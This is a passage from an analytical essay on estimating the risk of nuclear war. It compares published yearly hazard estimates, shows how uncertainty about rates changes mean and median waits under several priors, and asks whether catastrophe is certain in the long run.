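The mean wait is close to 1/(aq) in every case, and the longest is 48 times the shortest. The median is always 69% or 70% of the mean.

Loewe's medians for the middle row are about 57, 33, 19 and 14 years. The last three are within about two years of the exact values, but the first is 13 years too short.

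The chance of catastrophe within the first year is one of the outputs that respond most strongly to the rates. With q at one third, the exact chance is 0.9% for the lowest crisis rate, 2.9% for the middle one and 8.3% for the highest. His own calculation for different escalation probabilities ranges from 1.0% to 4.9%. These figures contradict his further claim that about one run in forty ends in catastrophe within the first year "regardless of the scenario".

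### Over a year, a generation and a century

For a constant hazard λ, the chance of catastrophe within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and its elasticity with respect to the hazard is

λt/(e^(λt) − 1).

The elasticity of the chance of a catastrophe within t years with respect to the yearly hazard rate λ is close to 1 when λt is small, so doubling a small rate roughly doubles the chance. The elasticity falls towards zero as λt grows, because a chance already near 100% cannot rise much further. At RiskyMAD's hazard of 3.3% a year, it is 0.98 over one year, 0.59 over thirty years and 0.13 over a century.

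| Hazard per year | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |
| 3.3% | 3.2% | 28% | 63% | 96% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The highest hazard in the table is a hundred times the lowest. The chance of catastrophe differs by a factor of 95 over one year but only about ten over a century. Two people who disagree widely about the risk next year may therefore both expect serious trouble within a hundred years. Bunn makes this point to his students about the first row, where "even a 1/1000 annual chance adds up", though only to about one chance in ten over a century.

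The chance of catastrophe within a century flattens out as it nears 100%, which can make a valuable policy look weak. Suppose a treaty halved a hazard of 3.3% a year. The chance of catastrophe within a century would fall only from 96% to 81%, but the chance of getting through the century unharmed would rise from under 4% to 19%, about five times as high, and the mean wait would double from 30 to 61 years.

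The mean wait has the opposite fault, since it has no upper limit. Reducing the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year lengthens the mean wait from 1,000 to 10,000 years, but the chance of catastrophe within thirty years falls by less than three percentage points. For decisions about the next few decades, the chance of catastrophe over that period is therefore more useful than the mean wait.

### Published estimates of the yearly hazard

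Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ by a factor of more than sixty, but they do not all describe the same event. In its 2022 tournament, which Williams and colleagues summarize, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about three events of increasing severity. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the period to the end of 2030 were 4% for a single use of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, 0.5% for nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and 0.001% for nuclear weapons causing human extinction or something close to it. The nuclear specialists' medians were 4.5%, 1% and 0.02%.

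Superforecasters and specialists almost agree on the mildest event, although only four specialists answered that question. The superforecasters' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity is one-eighth of their estimate for 1,000 deaths, while the two groups' estimates for either event differ by at most a factor of two. For extinction, the groups' estimates differ by a factor of twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may disagree more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

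The next table converts a dozen estimates, treating each as a constant hazard. For the 2022 tournament, it uses periods of nine years for the forecasts to 2030 and 79 years for those to 2100, as Williams and colleagues seem to have done.

| Estimate | Event | Hazard per year | Mean wait (years) | Median wait (years) | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loewe, 2026 | Accidental nuclear winter | 3.3% | 30 | 21 | 63% |
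| Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2% | 50 | 35 | 45% |
| Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, 2019 | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 91 | 63 | 28% |
| Hellman | Nuclear war | 1% | 100 | 69 | 26% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | Mistaken US–Russian nuclear war | 0.9% | 111 | 77 | 24% |
| Specialists surveyed in 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% | 146 | 101 | 19% |
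| Superforecasters, 2022 | One use of a weapon kills over 1,000 | 0.45% | 220 | 153 | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 263 | 182 | 11% |
| Specialists, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 0.26% | 390 | 270 | 7% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% | 950 | 660 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity killed | 0.05% | 1,940 | 1,340 | 1.5% |
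| Superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 1,990 | 1,380 | 1.5% |

The estimates for nuclear war or nuclear use in general run from 0.45% to 2% a year, a factor of four to five. Those for a war that kills more than 10 million people run from 0.05% to 0.26%, a factor of five. Much of the spread in the whole table therefore comes from mixing different events.

Loewe's hazard for nuclear winter, 3.3% a year, is higher than every estimate in the table for nuclear war itself, and 13 times the specialists' hazard for a war that kills more than 10 million people. A nuclear winter requires a nuclear war, so anyone who accepts his estimate must believe that nuclear war in general is at least that likely.

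The superforecasters' two rows show the same hazard, which is odd because a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is eighty times the threshold in the 2024 survey. The two panels may have held different views, or opinion may have shifted in two years. Possibly, too, people don't adjust very small probabilities much when the event changes.

#### How one average was made

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tried to combine evidence of several kinds into a single number. Its 1.1% a year for any nuclear war matches the simple average of four figures:

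- 1.4%, from one war with nuclear weapons in 74 years
- 0.39%, from a 2008 survey about nuclear wars that kill at least a million people
- 2.2%, from the 2005 survey of security specialists
- 0.40%, from superforecasters who in 2018 considered a deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021

The first figure includes the bombing of Japan, which happened when only one country had nuclear weapons, so nobody could retaliate in kind. Leaving out the bombing lowers the average only to 1.0%.

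The 0.38% estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is less stable. It is the average of 0.9% from Barrett and colleagues, 0.24% from a 2015 survey and 0.01% from the superforecasters, so the 0.9% supplies 78% of the total. The 0.9% is a median and covers only wars started by mistake. Using the mean of 2% from the same model would double the average to 0.75%. A geometric mean of the original three figures, the cube root of their product, would give 0.13%. The averaging method therefore matters about as much as the choice of evidence. Rethink Priorities calls its own figures "deceptively precise" and says it used a simple average because it lacked time.

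Even the conversion to a yearly rate can go wrong. Rethink Priorities found several apparent misprints in the 2015 survey and could not tell whether one set of answers covered 20 years or 25. For another question in it, about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, Williams and colleagues give 5% over 25 years in their text and 6.8% by 2030 in a table. The first is equivalent to 0.2% a year and the second, by their own conversion, to 0.45%.

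#### Disagreement behind the medians

A median also doesn't show how much the members of a group disagree. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the middle half of the specialists put the probability of a catastrophe by 2045 between 1% and 18.5%. Those probabilities convert to hazards of 0.05% and 1.0% a year, a twentyfold range. A quarter of the specialists were at least as pessimistic as Hellman, though about a narrower event. The middle half of the superforecasters gave probabilities between 0.15% and 2.3%, which convert to hazards from under 0.01% to 0.12% a year.

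The same survey gives some idea of which inputs the two groups disagree about. The median specialist saw a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States, with at least 500 military deaths, before 2030. The median superforecaster saw a 1.8% chance. Both said that such fighting would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. Applied to their different starting points, this gives a chance of about 16% for the specialists and 3% for the superforecasters. The specialists thus expect dangerous conflicts more often and also consider each one more dangerous, and the two differences multiply. (The respondents were not necessarily describing cause and effect, since fighting would also be a sign that relations had become worse than they thought.)

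Estimates of escalation within a crisis differ even more. Kwong and colleagues held three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China. Each used four fictional crises set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died. Participants estimated the chances of escalation through five further steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. For one China scenario, their estimates implied chances of the last step that differed by twenty orders of magnitude, from about 9% to practically zero.

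Such gaps are easier to understand given that probabilities along a chain multiply. A 10% chance at each of the five steps gives one in 100,000 for all five, while a 1% chance at each gives one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement about every step becomes a hundred-thousandfold disagreement about the result. Even a single question can contain a chain. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Such a death would require a war to begin, turn nuclear and reach London.

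These workshop estimates are values of q for particular crises. Converting them to yearly hazards would require the rate at which such crises begin, which the participants did not estimate, so none of them belongs in the hazard table.

Other figures that look new don't add a row either. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that in October a Lancet commission described the risk of human extinction this century from nuclear war and famine as "non-zero". The commission took its probabilities from the 2022 tournament, and extinction is a far narrower event than nuclear war. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a notice for a Harvard seminar, gives medians of 5% and 1% by 2045. These evidently come from the survey by Williams and colleagues, so counting them as a second survey would overstate the evidence.

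### What a tenfold disagreement leaves usable

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what would reduce it. Williams and colleagues asked about six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states and reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental use. The median specialist thought the six together would halve the risk of catastrophe, and the median superforecaster thought they would reduce it by 42%. In RiskyMAD, too, halving the crisis rate doubles the mean wait, whether it starts at 30 years or 300.

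Kwong and colleagues looked for the same kind of agreement using a measure they call the return on risk reduction investment. This is an elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of a nuclear attack on an American state falls when the probability of one step falls by 1%. For each participant, it equals the share of such attacks that would pass through that step. The three workshops ranked the steps fairly consistently, despite huge disagreement about the probabilities themselves. The highest steps ranked first because most routes to all-out war pass through them.

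A high elasticity is of little use if nobody knows how to change the input. Kwong and colleagues asked participants for a practical way to make the step they considered most important less likely. Participants often struggled to suggest one, especially for steps after the first nuclear use. Kwong and colleagues consider early nuclear alerts a more promising target. Many participants expected an alert before deaths passed 100, and governments have experience with alerts.

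Deciding how much to spend requires the absolute risk, and here a tenfold disagreement may or may not matter. Williams and colleagues asked how $500 million of funding would change the chance that governments set up the communications network. The specialists' median rose from 15% to 25%, and they expected the network to reduce the risk by a quarter. With a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2045, the money would lower that risk by

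0.10 × 0.25 × 5% = 0.125 percentage points.

The superforecasters' median rose from 10% to 18%, they expected a reduction of 15%, and their starting risk was 1%, so their result is 0.012 percentage points, about a tenth of the specialists'. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the minimum in the survey's definition, the cost per expected life saved is about $40,000 on the specialists' numbers and $420,000 on the superforecasters'. American regulators commonly accept costs of several million dollars per life saved, so the funding looks worthwhile either way. If it cost fifty times as much for the same effect, the figures would be $2 million and $21 million, and the decision would depend on which group one believed.

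Loewe similarly argues that someone like him is more likely to die in an accidental nuclear winter than in a car crash, even if his model is wrong by an order of magnitude. Car crashes kill about 0.01% of Americans a year. He is right about a tenfold error, because at a tenth of his hazard, or 0.33% a year, the risk would still exceed that from cars if a nuclear winter killed only one American in ten. But the superforecasters' hazard for a war that kills a tenth of humanity is about sixty times lower than his. If one American in ten died in such a war, the yearly risk would be about 0.005%, half the risk from cars.

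## What follows when the rate itself is uncertain

Published hazards for nuclear war differ by a factor of more than sixty. If a forecaster who can't choose between them puts their average into the formula for the mean wait, 1/λ, the answer is always too short, sometimes by a large factor.

### Averaging hazards and averaging waits

Suppose the hazard is either 0.1% or 3% a year, with equal odds. These values are close to the two ends of the published range. The average hazard is 1.55% a year, which suggests a mean wait of 65 years. But the mean wait is 1,000 years if the hazard is low and 33 years if it is high, and the average of those two is 517 years. The survival function is likewise an average of two exponentials,

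S(t) = ½e^(−0.001t) + ½e^(−0.03t),

which falls to one half after 84 years.

| | Using the average hazard | Averaging over both hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 1 year | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance within 10 years | 14% | 13% |
| Chance within 30 years | 37% | 31% |
| Chance within 100 years | 79% | 52% |
| Median wait | 45 years | 84 years |
| Mean wait | 65 years | 517 years |

The average hazard gives the correct probability of a catastrophe next year. Using it becomes less accurate over longer periods, and is least accurate for estimating the expected time to the first catastrophe.

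The error always goes in the same direction because of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. The graph of 1/λ is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above the curve. The average of two waits is on the line, and the wait at the average hazard is on the curve below it. Writing E for an average over the possible hazards,

E[1/λ] ≥ 1/E[λ],

and the two sides are equal only if the hazard is certain. For any fixed t, e^(−λt) is also a convex function of λ. Uncertainty about a constant hazard therefore raises the chance of survival over every period, compared with a known hazard of the same average size.

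Nearly all of the 517-year mean wait comes from the low hazard. If that hazard were 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, the mean wait would be about 5,000 years.

Loewe runs RiskyMAD with three crisis rates but does not combine the results. If the three rates are equally likely and the escalation probability q is one third, using the average crisis rate gives a mean wait of 21 years, while averaging the three waits gives 47 years.

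### A gamma distribution over the hazard

Uncertainty about a hazard rarely comes down to two or three values. Statisticians often describe it by a gamma distribution, which allows any positive rate and has the density

b^r λ^(r−1) e^(−bλ)/Γ(r).

Here r is the shape, b is a number of years, and Γ(r) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average hazard is r/b, and its standard deviation is 1/√r times the average. The distribution roughly describes what someone would believe about the hazard after seeing r events in b years.

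To find the survival function, one averages e^(−λt) over this density. Multiplying the two replaces e^(−bλ) by e^(−(b + t)λ), so the integral over λ has the same form as before, with b + t in place of b:

S(t) = b^r/(b + t)^r = (1 + t/b)^(−r).

This is the survival function of the Lomax distribution, also called Pareto type II. Integrating it over all future time gives the mean, and setting it equal to one half gives the median:

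mean = b/(r − 1), if r is greater than 1

median = b × (2^(1/r) − 1).

*Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) gives the same mean for the distribution, which it uses to model competing causes of death. The wait calculated from the average hazard is b/r, so the true mean is r/(r − 1) times as long.

Applying this to RiskyMAD requires a prior, a distribution describing what the forecaster believed about the crisis rate before counting any crises. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use a prior density proportional to 1 divided by the rate, because it is the same whether time is measured in days or years. After n events in T years, this prior leads to a gamma distribution with r = n and b = T. Loewe's four crises in forty years are compatible with rates that differ ninefold, and they give r = 4 and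 b = 40.

If q is exactly one third and crises are very short, the hazard of catastrophe is a third of the crisis rate, so b is 120 years and r is still 4. The mean wait is then 120/3, or 40 years, instead of the 30 that a known crisis rate of 0.1 a year would give. (Allowing for the length of crises adds four months to both means.) The median rises only from 21 to 23 years. The uncertainty affects very long waits most, raising the chance of no catastrophe for two centuries from about one in 800 to one in 50.

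### When the mean is infinite

The formula b/(r − 1) holds only when r is greater than 1. When r is 1 or less, the mean wait is infinite, but the median is still finite. The median is b when r is 1, and 3b when r is one half. Every possible hazard is positive and so has a finite mean wait, but the average over all of them is infinite because the distribution puts too much probability on hazards near zero, where the waits are very long.

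A uniform distribution has the same property. If every hazard between zero and 3% a year is equally likely, the median wait is 53 years and the mean is infinite. If a forecaster rules out hazards below one in 10,000 a year, the mean becomes 191 years. With a cut-off of one in a million, it becomes 344 years. The median stays at 53 years with either cut-off. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a hazard of one in 10,000 from one in a million, yet the mean depends heavily on which cut-off the forecaster chooses.

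Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, makes a similar criticism of distributions with infinite means. The mean depends entirely on waits far longer than any in the data, and some process that the model omits may prevent such long waits. Ord considers the median much less sensitive to them, but advises caution about extreme percentiles.

In RiskyMAD, the mean wait can easily be infinite when q is uncertain. With a uniform prior, the density of q after four peaceful crises is 5(1 − q)⁴. This density is still 5 at q = 0, so the average of 1/q is infinite, and so is the mean wait. The median wait is finite, at 55 years with the crisis rate held at 0.1. If q were known to equal its average of one sixth, the mean wait would be about 60 years and the median 42.

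A forecaster can avoid infinite means by describing uncertainty about the mean wait instead of the hazard. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) shows how to do this for an exponential distribution. One states an expected value μ for the wait's own mean and its relative uncertainty c, and the result is a Lomax distribution with

r = 2 + 1/c²

b = μ(1 + 1/c²).

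If the expected wait is 100 years and is uncertain by 100%, then r = 3 and b = 200, which gives a mean of 100 years and a median of 52. The mean is always finite because this method always produces a shape r greater than 2. That is convenient, but it excludes by assumption the very small hazards that make the mean infinite.

### Why the forecast falls with each quiet year

A known constant hazard stays the same however many quiet years go by. If the hazard is constant but unknown, quiet years make the high values less believable, so the forecaster's own estimate of the yearly risk falls. In the two-hazard example, the probability of the high hazard after t quiet years is

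e^(−0.03t)/(e^(−0.03t) + e^(−0.001t)).

The probability that the hazard is the higher of the two rates falls from 50% at the start to 30% after thirty quiet years and 5% after a century. Over the same period, the forecaster's estimate of the hazard falls from 1.55% a year to 0.96% and then 0.25%, and the expected further wait rises from 517 years to 715 and then 950. During quiet years, the estimate falls at a rate equal to the variance of λ under the forecaster's current beliefs, so it stops falling only when no uncertainty is left. If those beliefs start as a gamma distribution with shape r and rate b, the estimate after t quiet years is r/(b + t).

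*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan 2000, first published in 1963) reports the same pattern in air conditioning failures across a fleet of jet aircraft. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall with time, as if the equipment improved with use. But each aircraft had exponential waits between failures, with its own constant rate. The pooled rate fell because the aircraft with the highest rates failed early, so the long waits came mostly from those with low rates. Proschan explained this with the theorem that any mixture of exponential distributions has a failure rate that never rises.

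Vaupel and Yashin (1985) warn in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that misreading such a mixture can lead to bad policy. For example, released prisoners reoffend less often the longer they have been free. Each of them might be gradually reforming, or some might have reformed from the start while others never will, with a constant hazard in each group. In the paper's numerical example, 80% of a population has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a hazard of 0.01. The observed hazard begins at 0.05 and falls to 0.014 by time 75, although nobody's risk has changed.

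Nuclear risk involves one world instead of a fleet, and the mixture exists only in the forecaster's mind, but the mathematics is identical. Ord says that in such a case "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed". A government that saw the estimate fall from 1.55% to 0.96% over thirty quiet years could not credit its own policies with the difference, as it could if the danger itself had declined. Nor should a forecaster lower the 31% chance of war within thirty years because quiet years will be reassuring. The calculation already allows for that, which is why the answer is 31% and not 37%. (Anyone who thinks that survivors can't learn from their own survival would reject this updating altogether.)

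A forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall even while the true hazard grows. Ord considers a hazard that rises in proportion to time, k × t, where every value of k from zero up to some limit starts out equally likely. After a long enough peace, the estimate falls as 2/t, because the peace is evidence for a small k, and this lowers the estimate faster than the passage of time raises it. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, or if k can't be close to zero. Loewe, who expects crises to become more frequent, could therefore be right even if a forecaster's estimate kept falling.

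Proschan could distinguish the two explanations because each aircraft failed several times. There has been no nuclear catastrophe, but crises recur, and a forecaster can learn more by counting them than from the absence of catastrophe alone. With the gamma distribution for RiskyMAD, ten more years without a catastrophe lower the estimated hazard from 3.3% to 3.1% a year, averaged over the number of crises that might occur in that time. If there are none, the estimate falls to 2.7%. One crisis that ends peacefully leaves it at 3.3%, and two raise it to 4%, so the estimate can rise even after a decade without catastrophe. These figures assume that q is fixed at one third. A forecaster unsure of q would lower their estimate of it after each peaceful ending, which would offset some of the rise.

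### Choosing a prior when nothing has happened

With four crises on record, the choice of prior matters only moderately. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, compares several gamma priors that statisticians use when they want the prior to have little influence. The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, adds 1 to the shape, the Jeffreys prior adds one half, a "neutral" prior that Kerman proposes adds one third, and another adds nothing. For RiskyMAD with q at one third, the median wait is 18 years with the uniform prior, 20 with Jeffreys, 21 with Kerman's and 23 with the one that adds nothing. The mean ranges from 30 years with the uniform prior to 40 with the one that adds nothing. A known crisis rate of 0.1 also gives a mean of 30, but the uniform prior matches it only because it raises the average hazard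 from 3.3% to 4.2%.

The difficulty is much greater if one estimates the hazard of catastrophe directly from a record with no catastrophes in it. Laplace's rule of succession, an old answer to this problem, puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (n + 1)/(N + 2) after n events in N trials. Sevilla and Erdil show that this fails for events in continuous time, with the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at one in three. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. As the decade is divided more finely, the answer approaches 50%.

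The prior proportional to 1/λ gives results that don't depend on the unit of time, but when no events have been recorded, it gives a zero chance of ever seeing one. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event to the record. After T years without an event, the chance of t more such years is then T/(T + t), the same as under a uniform prior.

Ord describes how the astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same formula from different assumptions. Gott assumed that people know nothing about how long a thing will last and are equally likely to observe it at any point in its life. On this reasoning, a peace that has lasted 77 years has an even chance of lasting another 77. Ord points out that the argument depends on people knowing nothing else. People know a good deal about nuclear weapons, so the fact that both arguments give the same formula is weak support for using it.

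The next table applies three of the priors to the 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe from 1949 to 2026.

| Prior | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.3% | 28% | 56% | 77 years | infinite |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 15% | 34% | 231 years | infinite |
| Kerman's neutral prior | 0.4% | 10% | 24% | 539 years | infinite |

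Every row uses the same record, so the sevenfold difference between the medians comes entirely from the priors. Kerman designed the neutral prior so that the observed rate falls near the middle of the resulting distribution, but that property holds only if at least one event has occurred. This record has no events, so the property is not a reason to prefer the last row.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that using no real information is a poor choice in such cases. It discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before an X-ray, which has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, but doctors already know that the old agent causes a reaction in 0.15% of patients. A prior with that average and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75% reduces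 the upper limit to 0.11%.

Nuclear war has no old agent to compare with. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) attributes much of the uncertainty in this field to the lack of direct evidence. Forecasters can still form a prior from indirect evidence, such as crises, accident chains and false alarms. Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, right only to within an order of magnitude, can be represented roughly by a gamma distribution with r = 2 and b = 200, which has a mean of 1% and 80% of its probability between 0.27% and 1.9%. The mean wait is then 200 years instead of the 100 that a known hazard of 1% implies, and the median is 83 instead of 69. The chance of war within 30 years hardly changes, at 24% instead of 26%. Updating this distribution on the years without nuclear war since 1955 would be a mistake, because Hellman had already used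 them to rule out higher hazards.

### Which numbers to report

Some analysts respond to uncertainty by quoting a cautious upper limit, but this can mislead. Winkler and colleagues give an example involving the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 had correctly tested negative. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false positive rate. Using that limit as a cautious estimate gives a 1.8% chance that she was ill, whereas the average of the full distribution gives 5.3%. Similarly, overestimating the yearly hazard of war could make a fifty-year disarmament programme look pointless. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution, since different decisions depend on different parts of it.

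The probabilities of a catastrophe within a few stated periods convey most of that distribution. The table compares them with the median and the mean for four versions of RiskyMAD, all of which assume that crises are very short. When uncertain, the crisis rate has a gamma distribution with r = 4 and b = 40, and q has its posterior distribution after four peaceful crises. In the last row, both are uncertain and independent of each other.

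| Crisis rate and q | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and one third, both known | 28% | 63% | 96% | 21 years | 30 years |
| Rate uncertain, q one third | 27% | 59% | 91% | 23 years | 40 years |
| 0.1 and one sixth, both known | 15% | 39% | 81% | 42 years | 60 years |
| Both uncertain | 14% | 33% | 61% | 63 years | infinite |

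The last two rows have the same average hazard, and their chances of catastrophe within ten years differ by about one percentage point, but the mean time to a first catastrophe rises from 60 years to infinity. A forecaster who reported only the mean would seem to have gone from alarm to complete reassurance, even though the evidence was the same and the ten-year forecast was almost unchanged.

The median is more stable but should still be reported with a range. With both inputs uncertain, there is an 80% chance that the wait is between 7 and about 590 years. The forecaster should also state the priors, which affect the upper end of that range more than they affect the chance of catastrophe in the next decade.

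## Whether catastrophe is certain in the long run

Loewe argues that accidental nuclear winter is a "stochastic certainty" as long as crises keep occurring and can escalate, meaning that it will happen with probability 1 and the rates affect only when. He considers this conclusion, which hardly depends on the uncertain rates, more important than his estimate of the median wait.

### The argument

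The claim relies on a standard theorem about Markov chains with a finite number of states. It has three premises:

- Catastrophe is an absorbing state.
- Every other state has some route to catastrophe.
- The rates stay the same for ever.

Every state has a route to catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe within the next year is above zero from any starting state. Because the rates never change, the chance of surviving any given year is at most 1 − m, where m is the smallest of these chances for states other than catastrophe. The chance of surviving n years is then at most (1 − m)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In RiskyMAD, m is 2.9%, the chance of catastrophe in the first year for a world that starts in calm. The chance of surviving a century is therefore at most about 5%, and that of surviving a thousand years is less than one in a trillion.

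People made this argument long before RiskyMAD. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", as the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Hellman's 1980s essay *Nuclear War* compared deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with a six-chambered revolver will last six days on average. With 600 chambers the player has only a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but will still die eventually. Hellman concluded that freezing nuclear arsenals, or even halving them, would leave war just as inevitable.

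In his later chapter, Hellman endorses McNamara's warning that relying on nuclear weapons indefinitely will destroy nations. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, is more careful. He writes that even a very low yearly likelihood leads to near certainty over enough years, but adds in brackets that the likelihood must be "nondecreasing". The argument may therefore fail if the danger shrinks over time.

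### When the hazard falls

Let H be the sum of the hazards over all future time. The chance that catastrophe never happens is then

e^(−H).

If the yearly hazard is constant and above zero, its sum over all future years, H, is infinite, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is zero. If the hazard falls quickly enough, H is finite and that chance is above zero. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of human lifespans, calls this chance the "cure fraction".

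Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, modelled a yearly probability of war that shrinks over time. If it falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens is less than 1, whatever the starting value. If the reductions weaken at a constant rate, war is eventually certain because the yearly probability levels off above zero. For example, if a yearly probability of 2% falls by 5% in the first year and each later reduction is 5% smaller than the one before, it levels off at about 0.7%.

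Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, gives a convenient way to calculate the total. If each year's hazard is b times the previous year's, all future risk together equals

1/(1 − b)

years at the present level. He calls this number the "years at risk". For a hazard that falls 5% a year, b is 0.95 and the whole future carries as much risk as 20 years at today's rate. Starting from a 2% chance of war this year, the chance that war ever happens is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the hazard falls only 1% a year, the future carries 100 years' worth of risk, and the chance is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

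The table extends the calculation to other rates of change, always starting from 2% in the first year.

| Yearly change in the hazard | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years | Chance that war ever happens | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | none |
| Falls 5% | 27% | 33% | 33% | none |
| Falls 1% | 41% | 72% | 87% | 42 years |
| No change | 45% | 87% | 100% | 34 years |
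| Rises 1% | 50% | 97% | 100% | 30 years |
| Rises 5% | 74% | over 99.9% | 100% | 20 years |

The first two rows have no median wait because the chance of war never reaches one half. The mean wait is infinite in the first three rows because there is some chance that war never happens.

The Strategist quotes a similar sum by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by 20% each year after that, the total probability over all time is 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a very steep decline. The risk would have to halve every three years or so, and after thirty years it would be about one in 80,000 a year, far below any of the published estimates for nuclear war. Even a fall of 5% a year would mean halving the risk every 13 or 14 years indefinitely. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected a package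 of six policies to halve the risk, but a single halving doesn't change the long-run result.

War can be certain eventually even if the yearly hazard falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. If the hazard is 2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, its sum over all years is infinite and war is certain. Eubanks shows that the sum is finite if the hazard is inversely proportional to any power of time above 1. If that power is 2, the hazard is 2% in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.2% in the third, and the chance that war ever happens is only 3.3%.

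The true hazard must also be what declines. If a forecaster's estimate falls only because recent years have been quiet, while the true hazard stays constant, catastrophe is still certain in the long run.

A small permanent risk also makes catastrophe certain in the long run, even if other risks shrink towards zero. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on a hard drive and adds one more copy every year, replacing any drives that fail. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever. But if a comet strike could destroy every copy at once, with the same probability every year, the data will certainly be lost eventually. Likewise, a hazard of war that falls by 5% a year might level off above zero, for example because governments can't make their warning systems perfect.

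*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect the hazard to decline. It covers human extinction and equally permanent disasters, a narrower category than nuclear war. In its model, new technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous, and a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, and if the value of extra consumption drops steeply enough, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

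They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted such a turning point without defending it strongly. They partly answer it with a model that provides a mechanism, but that mechanism fits nuclear risk poorly because nuclear-armed states are rivals and no single planner sets the level of danger for all of them.

In the same model, stagnation makes catastrophe certain in the long run, because the hazard rate stays constant if technology never changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that if the world returned to its condition in 1924 and kept repeating the following century, one of the repeats would eventually end in catastrophe. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is usually lowest when technology grows at some rate above zero.

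### Learning from crises

These results contradict Loewe's reply to the argument from learning, because catastrophe is not certain if the crisis rate falls towards zero quickly enough, even if it never reaches zero. If RiskyMAD's crisis rate fell by 5% a year from 0.1, the world could expect about two more crises in total. With a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in each, the chance of catastrophe ever happening would be about 49%. If the rate fell by 1% a year, the world could expect about ten more crises, and the chance would be 96%.

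His reply is stronger against learning that happens only after a crisis. Nye objects in The Strategist that comparing deterrence to repeated coin tosses wrongly treats the years as independent. He says nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962. That is plausible, but such dependence does not by itself stop catastrophe from being certain in the long run. If each crisis halved RiskyMAD's crisis rate for ten years, after which people forgot and the rate returned to 0.1, the mean wait for a catastrophe would rise from 30 years to 38, but catastrophe would still be certain.

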